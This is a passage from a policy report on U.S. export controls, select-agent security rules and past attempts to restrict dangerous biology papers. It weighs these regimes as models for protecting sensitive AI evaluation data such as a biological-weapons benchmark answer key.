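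The exclusion also covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, tells its staff that fundamental research results intended for publication are not subject to export controls. But staff who receive a manufacturer's confidential production data for a controlled instrument may need a licence before sharing the data with a foreign colleague. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), which introduced controls on peptide synthesizers, therefore predicted licence applications for foreign students and faculty at American universities.

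Other countries decide for themselves which research their export controls cover. European export law has a comparable exclusion for basic scientific research, but in 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a manuscript on bird flu.

### Foreign nationals at home, and Americans anywhere

Under the deemed export rule, discussing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not apply when the listener is an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

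The rule is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, wording that also appears in the regional stability section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. That person may not need a licence for equipment technology, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, but even Canadians need one for know-how about producing listed pathogens.

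In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended stricter tests that would count a person's country of birth and treat any one of the six elements of "use" as enough to trigger control. Universities objected strongly, and the department abandoned both ideas in 2006. That is why a graduate student can usually operate controlled equipment without a licence.

Even when no controlled item is involved, a separate rule bars "US persons" from knowingly supporting the design, development, production or use of biological weapons in any country without a licence. "Support" includes any service or employment that they know may assist such work. The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to American companies including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. A visiting foreign scientist can therefore be a foreign person under the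 deemed export rule and a US person under this one.

The US-person rule has no exception for published information because it regulates help, not information. A scientist who knowingly explained open literature to a weapons programme would break it. The rule covers only people who know they are giving such help, so ordinary research and honest mistakes are largely safe. Export law does, however, count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The Commerce Department also plans a wider rule on Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence bodies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

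### The military list

The State Department's rules, known as ITAR, apply to a much smaller part of biology. They cover certain listed agents genetically modified in ways likely to make them persist longer outdoors or overcome detection, immunity or treatment. They also cover agents physically prepared for use as weapons, along with related equipment. Most natural pathogens stay under the Commerce rules.

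The conditions are tighter for items on this list. The exclusion for fundamental research applies only to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so it excludes company laboratories. Presenting information at a conference makes it public only if the conference is in the United States. The State Department counts every citizenship a person holds or has held, so the Iranian-born Canadian would also count as Iranian. Americans who train foreigners to make or use a listed item may need approval even if everything they teach is already public.

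A modified pathogen can thus move from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's because of what researchers expect the modification to do, even though they may not know its effect before the experiment.

### From toxins to instruments

The bureau's addition of marine toxins in January 2023 (brevetoxins, gonyautoxins, nodularins and palytoxin) was conventional. New methods had made them easier to isolate and purify, and the bureau feared that a weapons maker could exploit the lack of controls. It received two comments on its proposal, one of which was about vaccine patents. The lists can also shrink when the burden on medicine outweighs the risk. The rule that added the marine toxins removed cholera toxin, which had become common in biomedical research and is less toxic to cells than other listed toxins.

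The bureau's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), an interim final rule that took effect on January 16, controls advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells at once, and certain mass spectrometers designed to analyse whole proteins. The bureau was more concerned about the large, high-quality biological datasets these machines produce than about someone using the machines to make a pathogen. It feared that countries of concern would train AI systems on this data for military purposes, such as human performance enhancement, new materials and "possibly biological weapons".

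An exporter needs a licence for every country outside a group of close partners. For China, Russia and some others, officials presume denial. Instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices are exempt. The bureau expected about 1,170 more licences a year, compared with 40 for the peptide synthesizer rule a month earlier.

But the rule's technology entry covers know-how for developing or producing the instruments, not the data they generate. A laboratory that already owns a flow cytometer can therefore send its results abroad unless another entry covers them. The bureau chose to control the instruments, a bottleneck it could define, and nobody has yet written a comparable entry for the data.

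The rule's status is unclear. WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) reported that the controls were among those that appeared to survive the new administration's regulatory freeze. In December 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations cleared a final version, and Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025) expected publication within a week. A later regulatory agenda, summarised by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, still listed the final rule as forthcoming and said it would add controls on some biotechnology equipment and revoke those on flow cytometers. As of December 2026 the bureau did not appear to have published it.

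The January 2025 rule placed one of its licence requirements for laboratory equipment in a numbered paragraph of the regional stability section. In June 2026, however, the online code (eCFR) showed a control on AI model weights under that number, and the section's list of licence requirements had no entry for the equipment. Two rules issued in the same week may have been given the same number through a clerical error. The omission does not show that the equipment control has lapsed, because the January 2025 rule also created a national security requirement in another section. A November 2026 rule has since removed the model-weight control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

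Meanwhile, the Treasury has moved in the opposite direction on flow cytometers. In October 2026 it proposed restricting American investment in foreign biotechnology, including businesses that develop or produce certain flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). If both plans go ahead, an American company might be allowed to sell a flow cytometer to a Chinese laboratory but not to invest in a Chinese firm that makes them.

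### What the controls achieve

Iraq's purchases in the 1980s show why governments wanted export controls. They also suggest that a weapons programme that needs particular supplies is easier to obstruct if the main suppliers all refuse to sell. It is much harder to establish whether the biological controls have stopped such a programme, because a refused licence does not show what the buyer would have done or whether the buyer found another seller.

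The published enforcement cases give only a partial picture. In August 2026 Plexon, a Texas neuroscience company, settled allegations that it had exported eight neural recording systems, worth about $180,000, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences without licences. Even lightly controlled equipment needed a licence because the academy was on the government's list of restricted organisations. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports a $1.7 million penalty, which the bureau suspended for five years and will waive if the company passes an external audit and commits no further violations.

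Two university cases, by contrast, involved no alleged weapons programme. In 2021 Princeton agreed to pay $54,000 over 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogen strains to research institutions abroad. In 2024 Indiana University settled a case about genetically modified fruit flies that carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin, and paid no fine. These cases show that the bureau enforces the rules against legitimate scientists, and perhaps that the rules are easy to overlook, but they are weak evidence that the controls stop dangerous people.

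All three cases concern physical shipments, which are far easier to track than conversations, as the Corson panel pointed out in 1982. The largest recent penalties involve semiconductors. Miller & Chevalier describe settlements of about $252 million with Applied Materials and $140 million with the chip-design company Cadence. Biology has had no penalties on that scale, which could be because violations are rarer, the goods are cheaper or investigators are focusing on other fields.

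Foreign availability also limits the controls. A law firm's commentary on the synthesizer software rule, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Expands Controls On Biotech Software In Final Rule* (Mondaq, 2021), argues that unilateral controls hurt American exporters "without meaningfully constraining access to the controlled technologies", and therefore welcomes the bureau's decision to wait for the Australia Group. The January 2025 rule did not rest on a decision by the group. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025) objected that the instruments serve overwhelmingly civilian purposes such as cancer research, and that the rule would make American companies lose market share to other suppliers. The council represents companies that could lose sales, but its point about other suppliers does not depend on that interest. Even joint action leaves out China and Russia, and most listed pathogens exist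 in nature or in collections around the world.

Critics outside the group have a different complaint, that its controls conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits its parties to the "fullest possible" exchange for peaceful purposes. The group's secretariat replies, in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, that its activities do not hinder legitimate trade. That is an overstatement, because a licence requirement hinders trade by design, although most applications may well succeed. A better defence is that shared lists let members trade equipment with one another fairly freely.

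The official estimates of the burden on universities omit most of it. The bureau allows about 30 minutes per application, roughly the time it takes to complete the form. That excludes the work of deciding whether an application is needed, which involves classifying equipment, checking visitors' citizenship and residence, reading sponsors' contracts for publication limits and keeping records. The fundamental research exclusion exempts most academic biology from licensing, but a university has to do some of this work to know that the exclusion applies.

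In 2007 a committee appointed by the Commerce Department and led by Norman Augustine, a former chairman of Lockheed Martin, concluded that the deemed export rule no longer served its purpose effectively. It recommended focusing on the technologies that matter most to security and treating "trusted entities" with good internal controls more quickly. The department kept the rule. Under the committee's proposal, the department would have approved an institution's safeguards instead of licensing each exchange, which is close to what people who share sensitive test data now want.

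### The regime against the five questions

The holder of the information first decides whether the controls cover it, and can ask the bureau for a formal ruling, due within 14 days under the regulations. This works reasonably well for equipment with measurable features, but the term "required" is vague enough that two careful lawyers could disagree about whether it applies to a paragraph of advice about a pathogen. A wrong guess can bring civil penalties even if the exporter meant no harm.

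Access depends on the recipient's nationality and, for foreign recipients, on a licence. The rules do not require general vetting of Americans, so an untrained citizen who intends harm can receive controlled know-how without a licence, as long as the person sharing it does not know of a forbidden use. A distinguished British virologist may have to wait weeks for the same document. Nationality is a defensible proxy for risk when the aim is to stop weapons technology spreading between states, but a poor one when the aim is to keep a dangerous protocol from an American who intends harm.

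Foreign experts can take part, but the licensing burden is heaviest for work on listed pathogens, where their help would matter most. A licence can name several people and last for years, so the delay in getting one is manageable for a long collaboration but not for a review that has to finish within a month.

The Commerce rules give little protection against leaks. They forbid unlicensed releases but set no general standard for locks, passwords or staff training. They do encourage encryption, because sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the owner does not deliberately store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Public records requests are a smaller risk because the 2018 export control law exempts licence applications and classification requests from release under FOIA.

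The burden falls mainly on people who have chosen not to publish. That is reasonable when secrecy is a sign of commercial or military value, but it is a poor fit when the owner has withheld the results because they are dangerous.

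## 1996 to 2026: security rules for people and laboratories holding select agents

Export law lets an American receive controlled know-how without a background check. The select-agent rules require a check of everyone, American or foreign, but only before access to a listed pathogen or toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers these rules.

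### From shipments to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with white supremacist ties, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded with a 1996 antiterrorism law that required HHS to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. The CDC's rule, which took effect in April 1997, required laboratories that shipped or received listed agents to register and to document each shipment, but it did not cover laboratories that only kept their existing stock. When letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001, the government therefore had no complete record of who held the bacterium.

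In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act barred several classes of "restricted persons" from possessing listed agents. It also made it a crime for anyone to hold a dangerous agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not justify. *Public Law 107–188* (2002) then extended registration from transfers to possession and use, and ordered a national database of who holds which agents and where.

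The attorney general gave the background checks to the FBI in January 2003 (FBI, *Supporting Statement A*, 2024). The FBI could not finish the first round before that autumn's deadline, so the agencies let laboratories and staff continue with provisional approval, according to the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS, 2005).

In July 2010 President Obama issued an order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that cited concerns that uneven oversight and costly compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". The order required the departments to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so that the strictest security would apply to a shorter list. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added the tier to HHS's rules that October. By the end of 2024 Tier 1 had 14 entries, including the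 anthrax bacterium and the Ebola, smallpox and foot-and-mouth viruses.

### How a laboratory registers

A laboratory applies to the CDC for agents that threaten only people and to the Agriculture Department for agents that threaten only animals or plants. If it wants both kinds, or an agent that threatens both people and animals, it chooses either agency as its lead. The application describes the facility, the agents, the planned work and the rooms, and names everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit to check the application, and the programme issues a certificate only once the laboratory meets the rules.

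The certificate usually lasts three years and covers only the agents and work it describes, so a laboratory that changes its plans may have to amend it. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, more than half of them changes to the stated objectives of a research project. A laboratory also needs approval before each transfer. The programme approved 231 transfers that year, and laboratories cancelled 47 of them before shipping.

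Hospital and diagnostic laboratories do not have to register merely because a listed agent turns up in a patient's sample. They must report the finding and then either register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024, the programme received 1,484 reports of agents found in diagnosis or verification, from registered and unregistered laboratories combined.

### How a person gets access

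The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) sets out the background check, which works as follows:

1. The applicant sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints.
2. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration and national security databases. They also look at Canadian police records, mental health records held by the military and veterans' departments, and the FBI's own classified files.
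3. The FBI determines whether the applicant is a "restricted person" and reports the result to the CDC or the Agriculture Department.
4. That agency grants or refuses access.

The law bars anyone from holding select agents who is a fugitive, uses illegal drugs, is in the country unlawfully or was dishonourably discharged from the military. It also bars people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and people whom a court or other authority has found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution. These grounds closely resemble the federal grounds for denying someone a gun. Two further grounds cover members of terrorist organisations and, unless they are permanent residents of the United States, nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism.

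The agencies have more discretion over people whom federal authorities reasonably suspect of committing terrorist crimes, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation or acting for a foreign power. Under *Title 42, § 262a* of the U.S. Code, the responsible department may limit or deny these people's access to select agents after consulting the attorney general.

Some of the grounds for denying access to select agents have little to do with bioterrorism. A scientist who has used marijuana within the past year can lose access, even in a state where the drug is legal, because federal law still prohibits it.

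An approval lasts three years. During that time, the FBI receives an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. It also enrols foreign-born applicants in a second alert system, run by the Department of Homeland Security.

For Tier 1 agents the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability itself. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* requires an assessment before access begins, and the regulations require the laboratory to continue assessing people afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour or circumstances, including their own. The FBI checks official records for a fixed set of facts, whereas the laboratory's assessment depends on what colleagues notice and are willing to report, and institutions largely set their own criteria.

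### What the rules protect, and what they leave alone

Every registered laboratory must write a security plan based on the risks at its own site. The eCFR's *§ 331.11 Security*, the version of the rule for plant pathogens, requires the plan to cover physical security, inventory control and information systems. The laboratory must record what it holds, where it is kept and who has used it. It must audit a collection when the collection moves, when the scientist in charge arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss.

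The network rules mainly protect the systems that run the locks, alarms and inventories. Only authorised users may connect to these systems, each user should see only what their job requires, and the laboratory must guard against malicious software. Its emergency plan must also cover a breach of these systems.

A few kinds of experiment need the programme's permission in advance, separately from any review by a funding agency. They include making a listed agent resistant to a drug in a way that could compromise control of the disease, working with genes for the most lethal toxins, and creating certain hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses. The programme received two such requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both. This requirement is the closest the rules come to controlling knowledge, but it covers only doing the experiment and keeping the product. The select-agent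 rules do not stop a laboratory that has permission from publishing the results.

The select-agent rules do not restrict what anyone may read, write or teach about a listed agent. After the anthrax letters, some people called for broad controls on research results and government vetting of proposals, as the National Academies noted in 2004, but the rules still cover only the materials and the work done with them.

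### The secrecy clause and the laboratories' safety records

HHS lists the register of who holds select agents as "Unclassified" in *SORN 09-20-0170*, the privacy notice for the database. But the 2002 law bars the main federal agencies involved from releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* (2010) reproduces the clause, which covers registration and transfer documents and information from them that would show which agent a particular person or laboratory holds. The clause also protects site-specific security measures and reports of thefts, losses and releases. Agencies may withhold the identifying parts of an inspection report only if they determine that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

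The clause makes sense because a public list of pathogen stocks and guard arrangements would help a thief, but it also made it hard for the public to find out which laboratories had poor safety records. In 2006, Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had become infected with *Brucella*, then a listed bacterium. The case became public in 2007 because a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, obtained the university's records under Texas law, which the federal clause does not override. The CDC suspended the university's select-agent work, and the university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

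In 2015 *USA Today* reported that federal regulators, citing the 2002 law, were refusing to name laboratories they had sanctioned for serious violations. The following year it reported that some of the CDC's own laboratories had faced sanctions. The second report strengthened the critics' case, because the CDC both runs and regulates laboratories, and the secrecy kept outsiders from checking how it treated its own laboratories.

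The case for withholding security plans seems much stronger than the case for withholding the names of sanctioned laboratories. Scientists who work on listed agents publish papers under their institutions' names, so a determined reader can already work out many of the places that have held these agents. The papers do not show what is in a laboratory's freezers today or where its alarms are, and an agency could withhold those details while disclosing that an institution had broken the rules.

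The programme responded by publishing totals. The CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced a report meant to improve public understanding of the laboratories and their oversight. The annual reports give numbers for the whole system but do not identify the laboratories behind particular incidents, so readers can tell whether reported losses have risen but not whether one institution has had repeated losses.

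### What the figures show

The latest annual report that the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* listed in July 2026 covers 2024. These are its main figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year's end | 230 |
| Institutions registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People approved for access at year's end | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
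| People refused as "restricted persons" | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one met the mental health ground. Nobody was refused on a terrorism ground. Four people appealed, all unsuccessfully. From the start of the checks to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 of them and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6 percent. These totals don't show whether the refusal rate is low because the checks deter unsuitable people from applying, because institutions screen them out first, or because few such people want the job.

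The losses and releases are less alarming than the words suggest. A "loss" is a failure to account for material. The laboratory later recovered the material in one of the nine cases, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping problems, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. A "release" includes a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and none of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, so most of the exposure occurred outside the laboratories that the programme registers and inspects.

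For comparison, USDA (2022) gives 13 losses, 158 releases and one resulting illness for 2020. The number of releases depends heavily on how often clinical laboratories come across listed agents and report an exposure, so the rise does not show that registered laboratories became less careful.

The programme reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since 2003 and caused no illness among the public. The National Academies found no public reports of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States between the 2001 anthrax letters and 2017. But biological attacks were also very rare before the rules existed, so their absence is weak evidence that the rules prevented any.

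Inspections also missed serious failures. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax bacteria that it believed it had killed. Dozens of laboratories, some of them abroad, had received the bacteria. The rules exempt properly inactivated material, so the approvals all depended on an inactivation step that had not worked.

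### What the rules cost research

Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, tried to measure how the two laws affected science. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions in published research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the laws. For comparison, they used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

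After 2002, more papers appeared in the field each year, more researchers wrote them, and more institutions worked together. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. That decline would be odd if the rules had caused it, because they affected such work least. Authors also left the select-agent fields faster than before, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research.

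The most striking result was that select-agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by the number of papers per million dollars of American research funding. Security and paperwork probably explain part of this increase, but the study cannot show how much. Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and some of it went to new buildings, vaccine development and scientists new to the field, all of which can take years to produce a paper. The number of papers per dollar might therefore have fallen even without new rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* does little to settle this, because that field did not receive a similar increase in funding. A count of papers also misses projects that scientists decided never to start.

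The growth in papers counts against the strongest prediction made at the time, that the rules would drive scientists out of the field altogether, but money may have outweighed the burden of the rules. The number of registered institutions has generally declined since 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and the end of 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 all said they no longer needed the agents, which does not show whether compliance costs had influenced their plans.

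### The authorised insider

In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation of the anthrax letters. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the conclusion is right, the attacker was a trusted expert on anthrax vaccines who had all the permissions he needed to work with anthrax.

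*Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), by a National Academies committee, found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with an origin in a flask that Ivins kept, but did not prove it, and the committee thought the government had overstated the strength of that evidence. The committee did not review the rest of the case, such as Ivins's working hours and emails, and took no position on his guilt.

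Part of the problem for the select-agent rules remains even if Ivins was innocent. No public record suggests that any of the statutory grounds for denying access applied to him in 2001, so he would probably have passed today's FBI check. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Most of that history was in treatment records, whereas the FBI checks for a formal finding of incompetence or a commitment to an institution.

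The Tier 1 suitability review, which grew out of an order President Obama issued five months after the case closed, is better aimed at this problem. But it has to identify an extremely rare kind of person. If the review wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 8,902 people with access, it would put about 89 people under suspicion, perhaps without finding a dangerous one. It may also discourage people who fear for their jobs from seeking psychiatric help. Inventory checks are of limited help, because microbes multiply and an audit of vials may not reveal the theft of a trace amount.

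### The programme as a model for AI test data

The programme works from a list of named agents, so a laboratory can usually tell whether the rules apply to it. The two departments choose the agents and must review the list at least every two years. A similar list of dangerous test questions would not work, because anyone could reword a question and publishing the list would disclose the questions it was meant to protect. But an owner could register a particular set of files, such as the answer key to a benchmark on weapons. Tier 1 is also a useful precedent, because the strictest duties apply to only a small subset of the listed agents.

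A person's FBI check can support approvals at several institutions, and at the end of 2024 the 8,902 approved people held 9,225 approvals. The same arrangement could help outside AI evaluators who work for several developers. Approval of a new institution can take years. One that applied in 2019 was approved in 2024, and four applications from 2022 and 2023 were still under review at the end of 2024. Delays this long would make the process unworkable for AI tests.

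Most foreign scientists are eligible. A Chinese citizen with a valid visa can pass the FBI check, even though they might need an export licence to hear unpublished instructions for producing the agent. But applicants must be in the United States to request a check, which is reasonable for someone who will work in an American laboratory but would exclude a reviewer in London who only needs to read a file.

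Unlike a CUI label, the secrecy clause can block a records request. If Congress wrote a similar clause for biological test data, it would need to address two problems shown by the Texas A&M case: state universities may still have to release their own copies, and secrecy meant to stop thieves can also hide a regulator's or a developer's failures. A copied answer key is harder to detect than a missing vial because the original stays in place. Protecting the key would take access logs and download limits, which are closer to the programme's network rules than to its inventories.

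Much of the programme's cost comes from containment rooms, shipments, inspections and stock records, which are unnecessary for controlling files. A system that used only the reusable background check and the security plan would be far cheaper to run, though developers would still have to pay for secure computers and staff to manage access.

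## 2003 to 2015: attempts to hold back unclassified papers

The select-agent rules let a registered laboratory publish what it learns, and the Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to what it publishes. So when an unclassified paper alarmed American officials, they could do little except ask the authors or the journal to hold it back. They did so in 2005 and again in 2011, when they also hoped to give the withheld details to a vetted group of readers.

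### Editors and advisers

In 2001 Australian researchers reported a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The next year *Science* published a paper by American scientists who had made live poliovirus artificially under Defense Department sponsorship. Some critics thought the paper would help terrorists, and others found it scientifically uninteresting. A congressman proposed a resolution accusing the journal of publishing a "blueprint" for terrorists (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, defended his decision but agreed that scientists should keep discussing how publication affects security.

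According to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, 32 journal editors released a joint statement at a scientific meeting in Denver on February 15, 2003. The editors accepted that some information is too dangerous to publish but doubted that any list or definition could capture it. They also promised to print papers in enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. If an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, the journal should have it modified or not publish it.

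Those commitments conflict in the cases that matter most, because the details that let a colleague repeat an experiment may also help an attacker. The statement did not explain how to choose between the commitments. In 2017 a National Academies committee found that journals still had no agreed guidelines for deciding when to change or reject a paper.

In 2004, a National Academies committee chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink wanted scientists to consider the risks much earlier, because by the time they submitted a manuscript, colleagues might have heard the results at meetings or in conversation. Its report, usually called the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved attention, defined mostly by their outcomes, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee still wanted some review before publication, but thought scientists and journals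 should run it voluntarily, without government regulation.

The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005 in response to the Fink report. The board could advise on publication only in narrowly defined circumstances and had no legal power to stop a paper. Between 2005 and 2012 it reviewed six manuscripts, all at the request of federal agencies.

The first two papers concerned the influenza virus that killed some 40 to 50 million people in the pandemic that began in 1918. The board recommended publishing both, with added text about the benefits to public health. *Science* published its paper with an editorial but without the added text. Kennedy then wrote that officials may advise a journal but cannot order it to drop a paper merely because they consider the findings "sensitive". If a paper was too dangerous to publish, he argued, the government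 should classify it. His position matched the 1985 directive, NSDD-189, but it offered no way to withhold dangerous private research, which the government generally cannot classify.

The board also cleared a paper on the genomes of smallpox viruses. In 2011 it reviewed a paper on an anthrax vaccine and found that its main problems were scientific. The board thought the paper would probably raise no significant security concern once the authors corrected weaknesses in their methods and interpretation.

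Six manuscripts in about seven years could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that few people recognise them. The American Society for Microbiology told the 2017 committee that 0.04 percent of manuscripts submitted each year to nine of its journals mentioned an agent covered by federal policy on dual-use research of concern, and that it had rejected none solely for that reason. Nobody collects such figures across all journals, so the number of papers that editors have changed or rejected is unknown. In 2007 the board had also proposed a broader system for overseeing research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response when the bird flu dispute began in late 2011.

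### The milk-supply paper, 2005

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu used a mathematical model to estimate the effects of a terrorist attack that put botulinum toxin in the milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper and sent reporters an advance copy under embargo. An assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then wrote to ask the journal not to print it.

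The journal delayed publication and extended the embargo while its representatives met government officials to discuss their specific concerns. The council of the National Academy of Sciences then decided to publish the paper as originally accepted, and it appeared that July. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, suggested in an accompanying commentary that the new advisory board use the episode as a case study.

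The department's letter was a request with no legal force. The 2017 National Academies committee explained that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict research results it did not pay for. The government has more leeway with research it funds, but its authority may be limited there too.

The request also came very late. Reporters already had the paper, so withdrawing it would have drawn attention to a document the journal no longer controlled. The meeting at least let officials explain which passages worried them, and the council listened before deciding to make no changes.

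### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, although milder cases had probably gone uncounted. It did not spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use to stand in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

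The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It said the journals could report the conclusions but should leave out the experimental details and the data on mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board judged that the security risk of full publication outweighed its likely benefits to science and public health.

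Under the plan, certain authorised researchers would still receive the full details of the redacted papers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board's chairman, Paul Keim, said the board did not want to withhold the information from people with a legitimate need to know, or to let the United States dominate a global issue.

Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, said that many flu researchers needed the details to protect the public, especially those already working with related strains. Philip Campbell of *Nature* also insisted that researchers must have access to the full analysis. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they eventually extended to about a year.

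### Why vetted readers never got the details

Someone had to choose the readers under the plan, and no existing body had that job. An American agency could have drawn up a list, but the virus was circulating mainly in other countries, and a list controlled from Washington would probably have drawn the accusations of dominance that the board wanted to avoid. Journals had reviewers who could judge the science but no way to vet them for security. An international body might have been more acceptable, but even in 2017 the National Academies committee found none that systematically considered how scientists should share dangerous findings.

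Existing American law would have made selective sharing harder. The National Academies committee noted that scientists who accepted limits on communication could have lost the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research. Sending a redacted passage to a health laboratory abroad might then have required a licence if the passage contained know-how for producing a listed virus.

If a federal agency had stored the details and sent them to approved readers, someone might have requested the agency's copy under the Freedom of Information Act. After the *Milner* decision earlier in 2011, the agency would have had fewer grounds for refusing.

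Francis Collins, the director of NIH, warned the board in a March 2012 briefing that redaction might jeopardise an international agreement. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, concluded the year before, countries share samples of flu viruses and related information. Many H5N1 samples come from developing countries, which expect to benefit from the research in return. If those countries concluded that richer ones were keeping useful findings to themselves, they might share fewer samples, and the world could take longer to learn of a dangerous new strain.

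In February 2012 a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended publishing the research in full, because the results would help countries watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The following month the NSABB considered revised versions of both manuscripts and reversed its advice. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, with further changes to the text. A third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's findings.

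The majority cited new evidence that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance, and the need for countries to share information freely. The minority replied that Fouchier's revised paper could enable misuse in the near term, and that existing surveillance was too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Keim had voiced the same doubt about surveillance. The objection was serious because a list of mutations to watch for is much less useful if few laboratories look for them or can act on what they find. But it applied more to the immediate benefit of publication than to the research's longer-term value for vaccines and drugs.

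In the same advice, the board still urged the government to develop "expeditiously" a mechanism for sharing sensitive scientific information with selected people. The White House issued a policy on federally funded dual-use research on March 29 (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*), but it mainly concerned project oversight. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

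The plan to publish both papers in full removed the most urgent reason to build an access system. In 2012, *Nature*'s editors adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or distributing them only to selected readers. Four years later, Campbell raised practical objections with the National Academies committee, and several of the five questions for judging a control come from those objections. He also said that redaction interferes with peer review and later research, and that uncertainty about publication may discourage young scientists from entering the field.

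An AI developer that wants to share a dangerous answer key would avoid some of these difficulties because it already holds the file, can choose its own reviewers and has not promised to publish it in a journal. It would still need a way to vet reviewers and, in some cases, an export licence. The bird flu plan also shows the danger of designing an access system late, because the board was still working on one while two journals waited to print and scientists around the world were asking for the details.

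### The Dutch licence

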